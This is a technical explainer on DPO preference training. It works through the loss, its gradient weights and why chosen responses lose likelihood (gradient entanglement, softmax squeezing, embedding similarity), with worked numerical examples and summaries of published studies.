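# Limiting the influence of rejected responses in pairwise preference training

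## Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Pairwise preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. It usually comes late in training a chat or reasoning model, once the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. Training tries to minimize a number called the loss. A widely used loss for preference pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The DPO loss decreases when the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one, which can happen because the better answer's probability rises or because the worse answer's probability falls. Several later methods limit how much lowering the worse answer's probability can contribute to reducing the loss.

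A preference pair contains two responses to a prompt x. The better one is the chosen response, y_w (w for winner), and the worse one is the rejected response, y_l.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.625 has probability 0.4.

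Real responses are much longer, so their probabilities are tiny. At 0.7 per token, a 200-token response has a probability of about 10⁻³¹. Researchers therefore work with the log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the response's probability and is measured in nats. Because the response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, the log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms. The three-token response has a log-likelihood of −0.92 nats, and the 200-token response has one of about −71 nats.

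A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The policy being trained is written π_θ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest use of the log-likelihood. Developers collect prompts with good responses and minimise the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of those responses:

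NLL = −log π_θ(y | x)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a response with probability 0.4 is 0.92, and it reaches zero only if the model gives that response probability 1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the responses in its data. The data includes no worse responses for contrast, so the loss doesn't identify what to avoid.

### Where the pairs come from

Preference pairs originally came from human annotators, who read two responses and record which is better, often on a scale. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives examples of a five-point scale, whose midpoint is a tie, and an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly keep only which response won and discard the strength of the preference. Human data is expensive and slow to collect. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000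 and delivers its batches over several weeks, and the buyer should expect to throw out a good part of the early ones.

In some domains, developers can build preference pairs without anyone judging the responses. For a mathematics problem, a correct answer can be the chosen response and an incorrect one the rejected response. For a prompt with a checkable constraint, such as a request for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, developers can sample one response with the constraint in the prompt and one without it, then store them under the full prompt as the chosen and rejected responses, respectively.

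According to Lambert, most popular DPO datasets now come from models, although the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In UltraFeedback, an early dataset of this kind, GPT-4 scored the responses. For the reasoning models in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI relied on a difference in model size, rather than a judge, to make the chosen response better than the rejected one. For each of 200,000 prompts, it took the chosen response from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected response from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

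The Olmo case also gives a reason to use rejected responses. The developers ran SFT, then DPO, then RL. More SFT on responses from Qwen 3 32B made their model worse, but the same kind of response became useful again when paired with a bad one. Between the SFT and DPO stages, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 66.2 to 70.7, though its score on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

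All of these pairs exist before training starts, whereas online DPO creates pairs during training. *Ministral 3* (2026) samples two responses to each prompt from the current policy, and a separate reward model estimates the probability that each one is better. A response that gets stuck in an endless loop automatically loses.

### From rewards to a loss

DPO rests on an assumption about how the labels arise. Suppose that every response has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good it is. The Bradley–Terry model, published by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, takes the rewards of two responses, r_1 and r_2, and gives the probability that a judge prefers the first:

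P(first preferred) = e^(r_1) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2)) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a gap of 1.10 gives three quarters. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference.

In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the pairs under this assumption and then use RL to find a policy with high reward. They do not let the policy go wherever the reward leads, because the reward model is only an estimate and a policy can exploit its errors. The standard objective is therefore to maximise

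(average reward of responses sampled from π_θ) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts, typically the SFT model (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π_θ has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over responses sampled from π_θ, and it is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The factor β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

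In a small example, *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) sets π_ref(y_w) = 0.4 and π_ref(y_l) = 0.1, which leaves 0.5 for all other responses to the prompt. If training moves the policy to 0.5 for y_w and 0.05 for y_l, and the other responses shrink in proportion to a total of 0.45, the policy's KL divergence from π_ref is 0.5 log 1.25 + 0.05 log 0.5 + 0.45 log 0.9, or about 0.03 nats.

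The objective has an exact solution. Define

π_ideal(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the objective for a prompt rearranges into −β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ideal) + β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the policies agree. So π_ideal is the best policy: the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β).

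Nobody can compute it directly, since Z(x) runs over every text that the model could write. DPO avoids the sum by turning the formula round and solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π_ideal(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Bradley–Terry needs only that difference. The remaining step is to put the policy in training where π_ideal stands. Write ρ_w = π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) and ρ_l = π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) for the two probability ratios. The negative log-probability of the observed label is then the DPO loss:

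L_DPO = −log σ(β[log ρ_w − log ρ_l])

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. The quantity inside the sigmoid is the margin. DPO, at least in its original offline form, needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO has to hold two models in memory at once, compared with four for classic RLHF.

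At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both ratios are 1 and the margin is 0. The loss is therefore −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693 for every pair and every β. With β = 0.1, a common setting, moving the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses to 0.5 and 0.05 gives ρ_w = 1.25 and ρ_l = 0.5. The margin becomes 0.1 × log 2.5 ≈ 0.092, and the loss falls to about 0.648.

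A positive margin means that the chosen response has become more probable relative to the rejected one since training began, but the rejected response may still be the more probable of the two. Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Mistral family on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. After DPO with β = 0.1, the margin was positive for 71.8% of the pairs, but the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 49.5%, up from 43.5% before DPO.

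### What the ideal solution requires

If the labels follow Bradley–Terry, and the data and the model are rich enough, minimising the DPO loss gives π_ideal, the same policy as the RLHF objective. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that developers often receive a preference dataset with no way to check the Bradley–Terry assumption.

Even where it holds, the ideal policy can be far from the reference policy. If judges prefer y_w three times out of four, the reward gap is log 3 ≈ 1.10. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of y_w against y_l by exp(1.10/0.1), or roughly 59,000, which raises them from 4:1 to about 236,000:1.

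When a pair appears only once, y_w wins every comparison of the two responses in the data. No finite margin minimises the loss for that pair, because a larger margin always lowers it. In practice, something else has to stop the margin from growing, such as the effect of other pairs on the same parameters or the end of training. The Olmo developers made a single pass over their pairs and found early stopping important. Mistral AI instead changed the labels. Its loss counts each response as the winner in proportion to the reward model's estimated probability that it wins, so each pair has a finite target, the margin at which σ(margin) equals the estimated probability for y_w.

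The choice of β matters for the same reason. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models at several values of β and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. The Mistral model scored 7.57 before DPO, 14.03 with β = 0.1 and 16.25 with β = 0.01, then dropped to 12.36 at 0.005. The other model, Tulu 2, did best at 0.02 and produced degenerate text at 0.005. Lowering β to loosen the tie to the reference policy helped up to a point, but the best values were close to those that did harm.

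### The gradient and its two weights

Training lowers the loss in small steps, each in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is the vector of the loss's slopes with respect to the parameters. For DPO the gradient takes two lines. The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m). The margin itself is β[log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x)] plus a constant from the frozen reference policy. By the chain rule,

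∇L_DPO = −βσ(−m) · [∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)]

A training step therefore pushes up on the chosen log-likelihood and down on the rejected one. The factor on the upward push is the chosen weight, d_w, and the factor on the downward push is the rejected weight, d_l. In DPO they are the same number:

d_w = d_l = βσ(−m)

Both weights start at β/2, which is 0.05 in the example, because σ(0) is one half. They shrink together as the margin grows, and rise towards a limit of β if the margin turns negative. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks badly relative to the reference policy.

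The shrinking is slow when β is small. These are the values for β = 0.1:

| ρ_w/ρ_l | Margin | Loss | d_w and d_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| 2.5 | 0.092 | 0.648 | 0.048 |
| about 59,000 | 1.10 | 0.288 | 0.025 |
| about 3.5 billion | 2.20 | 0.105 | 0.010 |

The probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one has to grow by a factor of 59,000 before the weights fall to half their starting value. For responses of hundreds of tokens, this is a smaller change than it sounds, because it amounts to 11 nats spread over the two texts. Still, it means DPO keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response long after it has become very unlikely.

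The ratio of the rejected weight to the chosen weight, k = d_l/d_w, is 1 at every step and for every pair, because Bradley–Terry depends on a difference of rewards and both terms of a difference count equally. The derivation doesn't show whether equal weights give a better model than, say, a rejected weight that fades out early. There is reason to doubt that they do, because in practice the chosen response often becomes less likely during DPO training too. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the rejected response's dominant influence on the loss, while Pan and colleagues ask whether the two responses contribute symmetrically at all.

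## Why pushing rejected responses down can lower the chosen ones

DPO often makes chosen responses less likely, even though it pushes their log-likelihood up with the same weight that it uses to push the rejected responses down. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses. The term also covers a single pair whose chosen response ends up less likely than it began.

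Three features of DPO training contribute to the drop in the chosen response's probability. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses compare, so it can improve while both fall. The model uses the same parameters for both responses, so an update that changes one probability also changes the other. Finally, when training lowers the probability of an already unlikely output, the softmax, which turns the model's raw scores into probabilities, can lower the probability of nearly every other output too.

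### A loss that depends only on a ratio

Starting from the reference policy of the running example, training might end up at policy A or policy B:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All others | ρ_w/ρ_l | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.8999 | 250 | 0.455 |
| Policy B | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.626 |

Policy A has a lower loss than policy B, even though it produces the chosen response only 10% of the time, compared with 80% for policy B. The other 90% of the time, policy A produces responses that nobody has compared with any others. Its loss is lower because it made the rejected response a thousand times less likely and the chosen response only four times less likely.

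The RLHF objective would usually rank B above A instead. Suppose y_w has a reward of 1.10 and y_l a reward of 0. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.39 nats for A and 0.34 for B, a difference that barely affects the score at β = 0.1. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on average reward, and B scores higher unless the other responses have an average reward above about 1.03, nearly that of y_w. The DPO loss contains no term for those other responses.

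In the example, the chosen response starts at a probability of 0.4 and cannot go above 1, so raising it can add at most log 2.5, or 0.92 nats, to the difference of log-ratios. Lowering the rejected response can add any amount, because its log-probability has no lower limit. A realistic chosen response of 200 tokens starts at a much lower probability, so raising it can add far more than 0.92 nats, but the amount is still limited.

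Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a general version of this. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, it still does after we multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by the same factor and give the remaining probability to other responses in any way. Dividing policy B's probabilities for the two responses by ten, to 0.08 for the chosen response and 0.005 for the rejected one, leaves the loss at 0.626.

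This means that the loss leaves the level of the two probabilities open. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, go further and describe an objective whose solution has both of them falling. They start from the RLHF objective but apply the penalty only to the responses that appear in the data:

(average reward) − β · Σ π_θ(y | x) log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], summed over y_w and y_l only

If the KL sum in the objective is truncated to the two responses in the pair, solving for the reward and substituting into Bradley–Terry still gives the ordinary DPO loss, as it does with the full objective. But the truncated sum is not a KL divergence and can be negative, so a policy can improve its score by moving probability from those two responses to others.

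How far it should go follows from a short argument. Move a sliver of probability from a response y in the pair to the best response outside it, whose reward is r_out. Per unit of probability moved, the objective changes by r_out − r(y) + β(log ρ + 1), where ρ is the probability ratio of y. At an optimum no such move can help, so

log ρ ≤ (r(y) − r_out)/β − 1

If some response outside the pair is at least as good as y, the right-hand side is at most −1, and the probability of y falls to at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference value. In the running example, the probability of the chosen response would drop from 0.4 to 0.147 or less, and that of the rejected one from 0.1 to 0.037 or less. The condition is easy to meet because a dataset often has two responses to a prompt, and the model could write an enormous number of others.

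The same loss can also be derived from the full RLHF objective, which does not create this incentive, so the lemma cannot show that gradient descent will move toward the low solution. Asadi and colleagues found that a larger β still kept Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, closer to its reference policy on freshly sampled responses, although the loss does not include such responses. However, they also saw the sum of the two log-ratios drop sharply during DPO training. Their method, C2-DPO, adds constraints on how much the pair's probability mass can differ between the reference and trained policies. In their tests on two datasets, with models of up to 13 billion parameters, it beat plain DPO on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational answers.

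In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) examine the slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability, instead of the loss's minimum. The slope for the rejected response is larger than the slope for the chosen one by a factor of π_θ(y_w)/π_θ(y_l), which in the running example is 4 at the start and 1,000 at policy A. As the rejected probability goes to zero, the rejected slope grows without limit while the chosen slope shrinks towards zero. The "3D" stands for a drastic drop in the rejected likelihood, a degradation of training into mere suppression of rejected responses, and a dispersion of probability to responses that are not in the data.

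Much of that contrast arises because the slopes are taken with respect to probabilities, while training adjusts parameters. A given change in the parameters moves a tiny probability by a tiny amount, because ∇π = π∇log π. Multiplying the slopes by the probabilities cancels the exploding factor and leaves the two equal weights d_w and d_l. The chosen slope also vanishes slowly. At β = 0.1, with the chosen probability fixed, the rejected probability has to fall by a factor of about 59,000 to halve the chosen slope from its starting value. So the slopes alone do not establish that suppression comes to dominate.

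Yan and colleagues ran a more informative simulation, in which they trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in a preference pair. The chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it as training continued, and the two unseen responses gained what the others lost. The effect was mild when the chosen and rejected responses both started at a probability of 0.12, with the best response peaking near 0.6. Starting probabilities of 0.02 represented responses from another model. The toy setting exaggerates the effect compared with real language models, but in both, all responses depend on the same parameters.

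### Shared parameters and gradient entanglement

If every response had its own adjustable probability, a chosen response that appeared in only one pair would always become more likely. Kim and colleagues derive this for a single step of gradient descent. They show that a response gains probability when it wins more often in the data than the current policy implies, which is always true of a response that has won its only comparison. Consistent with this, one step on a single pair in their experiment made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Most other responses were unaffected, though one similar in meaning to the chosen response also became more likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset of pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

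The spillover happens because the pairs train the same network. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) illustrates this with handwritten digits. When a small network learns that one image shows a 4, it also assigns a higher probability to 4 for images of a 9, because it processes the two similarly. Chosen and rejected responses are also similar, since they answer the same prompt, usually in the same language and style, and are identical up to the first token where they differ.

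Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out what this does to the two likelihoods. Write s_w and s_l for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods with respect to the parameters. A training step moves the parameters in the direction d_w s_w − d_l s_l. The rate at which a log-likelihood changes is the inner product of its own gradient with that direction:

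rate of log π_θ(y_w | x) = d_w‖s_w‖² − d_l⟨s_w, s_l⟩

rate of log π_θ(y_l | x) = d_w⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − d_l‖s_l‖²

In the first line, the term d_w‖s_w‖² raises the probability of the chosen response, as intended. The other term comes from the rejected response, and it lowers the chosen response's probability whenever the two gradients point in similar directions. Researchers call this coupling gradient entanglement.

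Let c be the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so that ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ = c‖s_w‖‖s_l‖. If c is zero or negative, the chosen response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise, whatever the (positive) weights. Chen and colleagues measured mostly positive values in models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, and then the outcome depends on the weight ratio k = d_l/d_w. The chosen log-likelihood does not fall if

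d_l · c‖s_w‖‖s_l‖ ≤ d_w‖s_w‖², which means k ≤ ‖s_w‖/(c‖s_l‖)

and the rejected one does not rise if

d_w · c‖s_w‖‖s_l‖ ≤ d_l‖s_l‖², which means k ≥ c‖s_w‖/‖s_l‖

Together these give

c‖s_w‖/‖s_l‖ ≤ k ≤ ‖s_w‖/(c‖s_l‖)

Chen and colleagues call this interval the disentanglement band, though they state it for the inverse ratio, d_w/d_l. Both responses become less likely when d_l/d_w is above the band and more likely when it is below.

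Suppose c = 0.6 and the rejected gradient is twice as long as the chosen one. The band then runs from 0.3 to 0.83. DPO has k = 1 and lies above it. With ‖s_w‖ = 1 and d_w = 1, the rates are:

| k | Chosen | Rejected | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | +0.40 | −0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1 (DPO) | −0.20 | −2.80 | 2.60 |

DPO widens the margin between the two responses fastest, but it lowers the chosen response's probability. Halving the weight on the rejected response makes the chosen response's probability rise instead, but cuts the growth of the margin by more than half. A loss function that protects the chosen response in this way will therefore tend to produce a smaller margin after the same number of steps.

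When the two gradients have equal length, the band runs from c to 1/c, here from 0.6 to 1.67, and always includes k = 1. DPO therefore lowers the chosen response's probability only when the rejected gradient is more than 1/c times as long as the chosen gradient, however similar the responses are. The required difference in length shrinks as the cosine c approaches 1. At c = 0.95, a rejected gradient about 5% longer is enough.

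A long rejected response can have a longer gradient because its log-likelihood sums over more tokens. Token probabilities also matter. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's raw scores is close to zero if the model is nearly certain of the token, and has a length of about 1 or more if the token is very unlikely. SFT makes the chosen responses more likely, which shortens their gradients, and DPO makes the rejected ones less likely. Both changes bring a pair closer to the point where k = 1 is too high.

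Chen and colleagues found that DPO often left the band when training the open research model Pythia-2.8B, and that both likelihoods tended to fall when it did. They propose reward calibration, which rescales the two gradients during training to bring k back towards the middle. The rates describe an infinitely small step of plain gradient descent on one pair, whereas real training takes finite steps on batches of pairs, with an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update. Chen and colleagues therefore use the formulas to find the signs of the changes and don't try to predict whole trajectories. The formulas also don't show where the lost probability goes.

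### The squeezing effect

Part of the answer to that lies in the last step of a language model's computation. For each position in a text, the network produces a raw score, or logit, z_i for every token i in the vocabulary. The softmax turns these into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

For simplicity, we can treat a training step as acting directly on the logits, with step size a. A step that lowers the log-probability of one token, y, lowers its logit by a(1 − p_y) and raises the logit of every other token i by a · p_i, where p_i is the probability of token i. The likely ones among these other tokens therefore get a large increase, and the unlikely ones hardly any.

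As an invented example, a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with one of four tokens. The rejected answer is Perth and the chosen one is Canberra. With a = 1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Token | Before | Perth pushed down | Sydney pushed down | Perth down, Canberra up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| Canberra | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.407 |
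| Melbourne | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.067 |
| Perth | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

Pushing Perth down lowers its probability, which was already near zero, by less than 0.008. Sydney gains 0.103, nearly all of it from Canberra and Melbourne, although the step did not target either of them. Their logits rose, but Sydney's rose much more, so their probabilities fell. If the same step instead pushes down Sydney, the most likely answer, every other answer gains probability.

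Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. They prove that in a simple softmax classifier, the token being pushed down always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The remaining tokens don't always fall, but they are more likely to all fall when the distribution is more sharply peaked or the token being pushed down is less likely. In a simulation with 50 classes, they pushed down a class with a probability of about 10⁻⁵. The top class rose and all the others fell, including three that had been fairly likely. When the distribution was almost flat to begin with, the same kind of push spread the probability evenly over the other classes.

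When training pushes Canberra up and Perth down in the same context with equal weights, the terms in p_i cancel. Only those two logits move, and Canberra rises to 0.407, as the last column of the table shows. Razin and colleagues pointed out this limit, and Ren and Sutherland accept it. In a real pair, however, the contexts are identical only up to and including the first token where the responses differ. Each later token of the rejected response has its own preceding text, so no upward push in the same context offsets the push against it. The resulting squeezing can reach the chosen response through the shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work. Their proof covers only the downward push, so the evidence that squeezing dominates in language models has to come from experiments.

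In one study, researchers fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the likelihood of responses that were not in the training data, such as rephrasings of the chosen and rejected answers. All of these responses became less likely during DPO. The chosen response also became less likely, but its likelihood fell more slowly than that of its rephrasings, which shows that the upward push had an effect but was too weak to raise the likelihood overall.

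To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. The sum of these rose from −113 to −63 nats within eight epochs (passes over the data). For comparison, the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves had risen from −130 to −90 nats during SFT. The model was becoming much more confident in its top choice of token, whether or not that choice was good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain why models sometimes start repeating phrases after such training.

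*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports the same pattern with smaller numbers, for Pythia-410M trained on Anthropic-HH with standard DPO. The chosen log-likelihood fell by 11.90 nats, which makes a typical chosen response about 150,000 times less likely, and the rejected log-likelihood fell by 26.35. The most likely tokens gained 5.85 nats, while the rest of the distribution lost 24.76. This fits squeezing better than it fits the random dispersion to unseen responses that Yan and colleagues describe, because most unseen responses lost probability too.

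Ren and Sutherland also tested this explanation. If the problem comes from pushing down unlikely responses, making the rejected responses more likely beforehand should reduce it. They ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before applying DPO. Other responses then lost likelihood more slowly, and the most likely tokens gained less. When Mouiche and Bahi tried the same approach, the log-likelihood of unrelated responses fell about a quarter less than under plain DPO, but that of the chosen response fell by 12.20 nats, which was slightly more than under plain DPO. Running SFT on both responses first seems to weaken the squeezing, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen response benefits.

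*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the account to models that take images as well as text. It attributes the squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability. The loss on such a pair may be small, but the gradient from the rejected response stays large and noisy. DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows, but this reduction is too weak to prevent the problem.

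### Where the lost probability goes

A fall in the chosen response's probability matters less if an equally good response takes its place. For example, a model that switches from "Yes" to "yes" is no worse. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. In 2024 they showed that catastrophic displacement can occur in about the simplest setting possible. Later analyses, including those of Asadi, Chen and Mouiche and their colleagues, build on that finding.

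The experiment used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model whether it agrees. The answer is a single token. Razin and colleagues gave each model one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on just one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen probability | Notable gains apart from variants of the chosen token |
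|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen answer, such as "yes" in lowercase or with a leading space. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to the opposite answer. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to output "Yes".

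Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to interference between many training examples or tokens, or to the SFT stage. With one prompt and one token per response, there are no other examples or tokens to interfere, and Razin and colleagues got similar results from base models without SFT. Squeezing at the softmax cannot be the cause either, because both tokens share the same context and their p_i terms cancel. The remaining candidate is the parameters below the softmax.

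The network encodes the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points in that direction.

An example with single numbers in place of vectors shows how this can favour the opposite answer. On a scale of agreement, Yes is at +1, No at −1 and Never at −1.5. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden embedding by (−1) − (−1.5) = +0.5, which is towards agreement. The logit of Yes rises by 0.5, that of No falls by 0.5 and that of Never falls by 0.75. No gains on Never, as intended, but Yes gains on both. In a real model the vectors have thousands of dimensions, and the step also adjusts the tokens'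 own vectors in favour of the chosen one, so the result depends on which effect is larger. The example still shows the main mechanism, which is that when two responses share most of their meaning, subtracting one from the other removes the shared part, and the remainder may point in an unwanted direction.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues compute a similarity score by summing each response's hidden embeddings over all positions, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. In the UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm preference datasets, this score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while measures based on overlapping tokens did not.

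They also found the problem in safety training, when they used preference pairs to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, with refusals as the preferred responses. The model's refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that comply with the request. A developer who watched only the loss or the margin would not have noticed, because displacement by definition happens while the loss improves.

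### How much of a fall to expect

There is an argument that falling chosen likelihoods are normal. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point to the SFT stage that commonly comes before DPO. If SFT uses the chosen responses and works well, the reference policy will produce responses with roughly the same distribution as the chosen ones. The average of log ρ_w over the chosen responses is then approximately an average over samples from the reference policy:

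average of log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over y sampled from π_ref = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

The average starts at zero and has to fall as soon as the policy changes, for better or worse, because the KL divergence between two different policies is always positive. When Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO without the SFT stage, they saw little trend.

The expected fall can be large. In the running example, let y_w have a reward of 1.10 and every other response a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy puts more than 99.99% of its probability on y_w. Yet the average log-ratio over samples from the reference policy is about −5.7 nats. In 40% of the samples, the response is y_w, whose log-probability rises by 0.92 nats. In the other 60%, the response has almost no probability under the ideal policy, and its log-probability falls by about 10 nats. A drop of several nats in the average chosen log-likelihood,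 or even the 11.90 that Mouiche and Bahi measured, can therefore occur even when the policy has improved.

However, this argument concerns an average over many responses and depends on the reference policy matching the chosen ones. It does not explain why the probability of "No" drops from 0.85 to 0.01 when "No" is the preferred answer to the only prompt in the training data. The ideal policy for that prompt would not move probability from "No" to "Yes" unless "Yes" had the higher reward. The argument also does not cover the base models in which Razin and colleagues found displacement without any SFT, or a model that complies with unsafe requests after training on refusals. Distinguishing an expected fall from a harmful one requires checking which responses gained probability, for instance by sampling from the trained model.

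## Supporting the chosen response with an extra loss term

In 2024, several research groups added a term to the DPO loss to try to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely, leaving the rejected term unchanged. Two of these losses, DPO+NLL and DPO-Positive, later became baselines for methods that directly limit the rejected response's influence. IPO and Cal-DPO instead set finite targets for the log-ratios, so that the loss does not push either response's likelihood up or down without limit.

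### Adding the NLL of the chosen response

DPO+NLL adds the SFT loss on the chosen response, with a constant α that sets its strength:

L_DPO+NLL = L_DPO − α log π_θ(y_w | x)

The added term settles how likely the chosen response should be, which DPO leaves open. In the running example, policy A (chosen probability 0.1) had a lower DPO loss than policy B (0.8). A large enough α reverses the order:

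| α | Loss of policy A | Loss of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 0.455 | 0.626 |
| 0.01 | 0.478 | 0.628 |
| 0.1 | 0.685 | 0.649 |
| 1 | 2.757 | 0.849 |

The new term adds α to the chosen weight and does nothing to the rejected weight:

d_w = βσ(−m) + α

d_l = βσ(−m)

With β = 0.1 and α = 1, DPO's contribution to the chosen response's weight starts at 0.05, so the extra loss term's contribution of 1 is 20 times as large. DPO's contribution, βσ(−m), shrinks as the margin m grows, while α stays constant, so the ratio rises to 40 at a margin of 1.10 and about 100 at 2.20. Cho and colleagues point out that the ratio is at least 10 at any margin, because βσ(−m) cannot exceed β.

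The weight ratio k therefore starts at about 0.05 instead of 1. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, that ratio is far below the disentanglement band of 0.3 to 0.83, so both responses become more likely, much as they would under SFT on the chosen responses alone.

These figures assume that the NLL is summed over the response's tokens. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) divides it by the response's length, so the constant added to the chosen weight is α/length. For a response of 200 tokens and α = 1, this is 0.005, a tenth of what DPO initially contributes to that weight. In the same entanglement example, k then starts at 0.91, slightly too high to protect the chosen response, and falls to 0.83 when the margin reaches 1.10, provided that the gradients don't change. Setting α = 1 can therefore give a light correction if the NLL is divided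 by length, or something close to plain SFT if it is summed.

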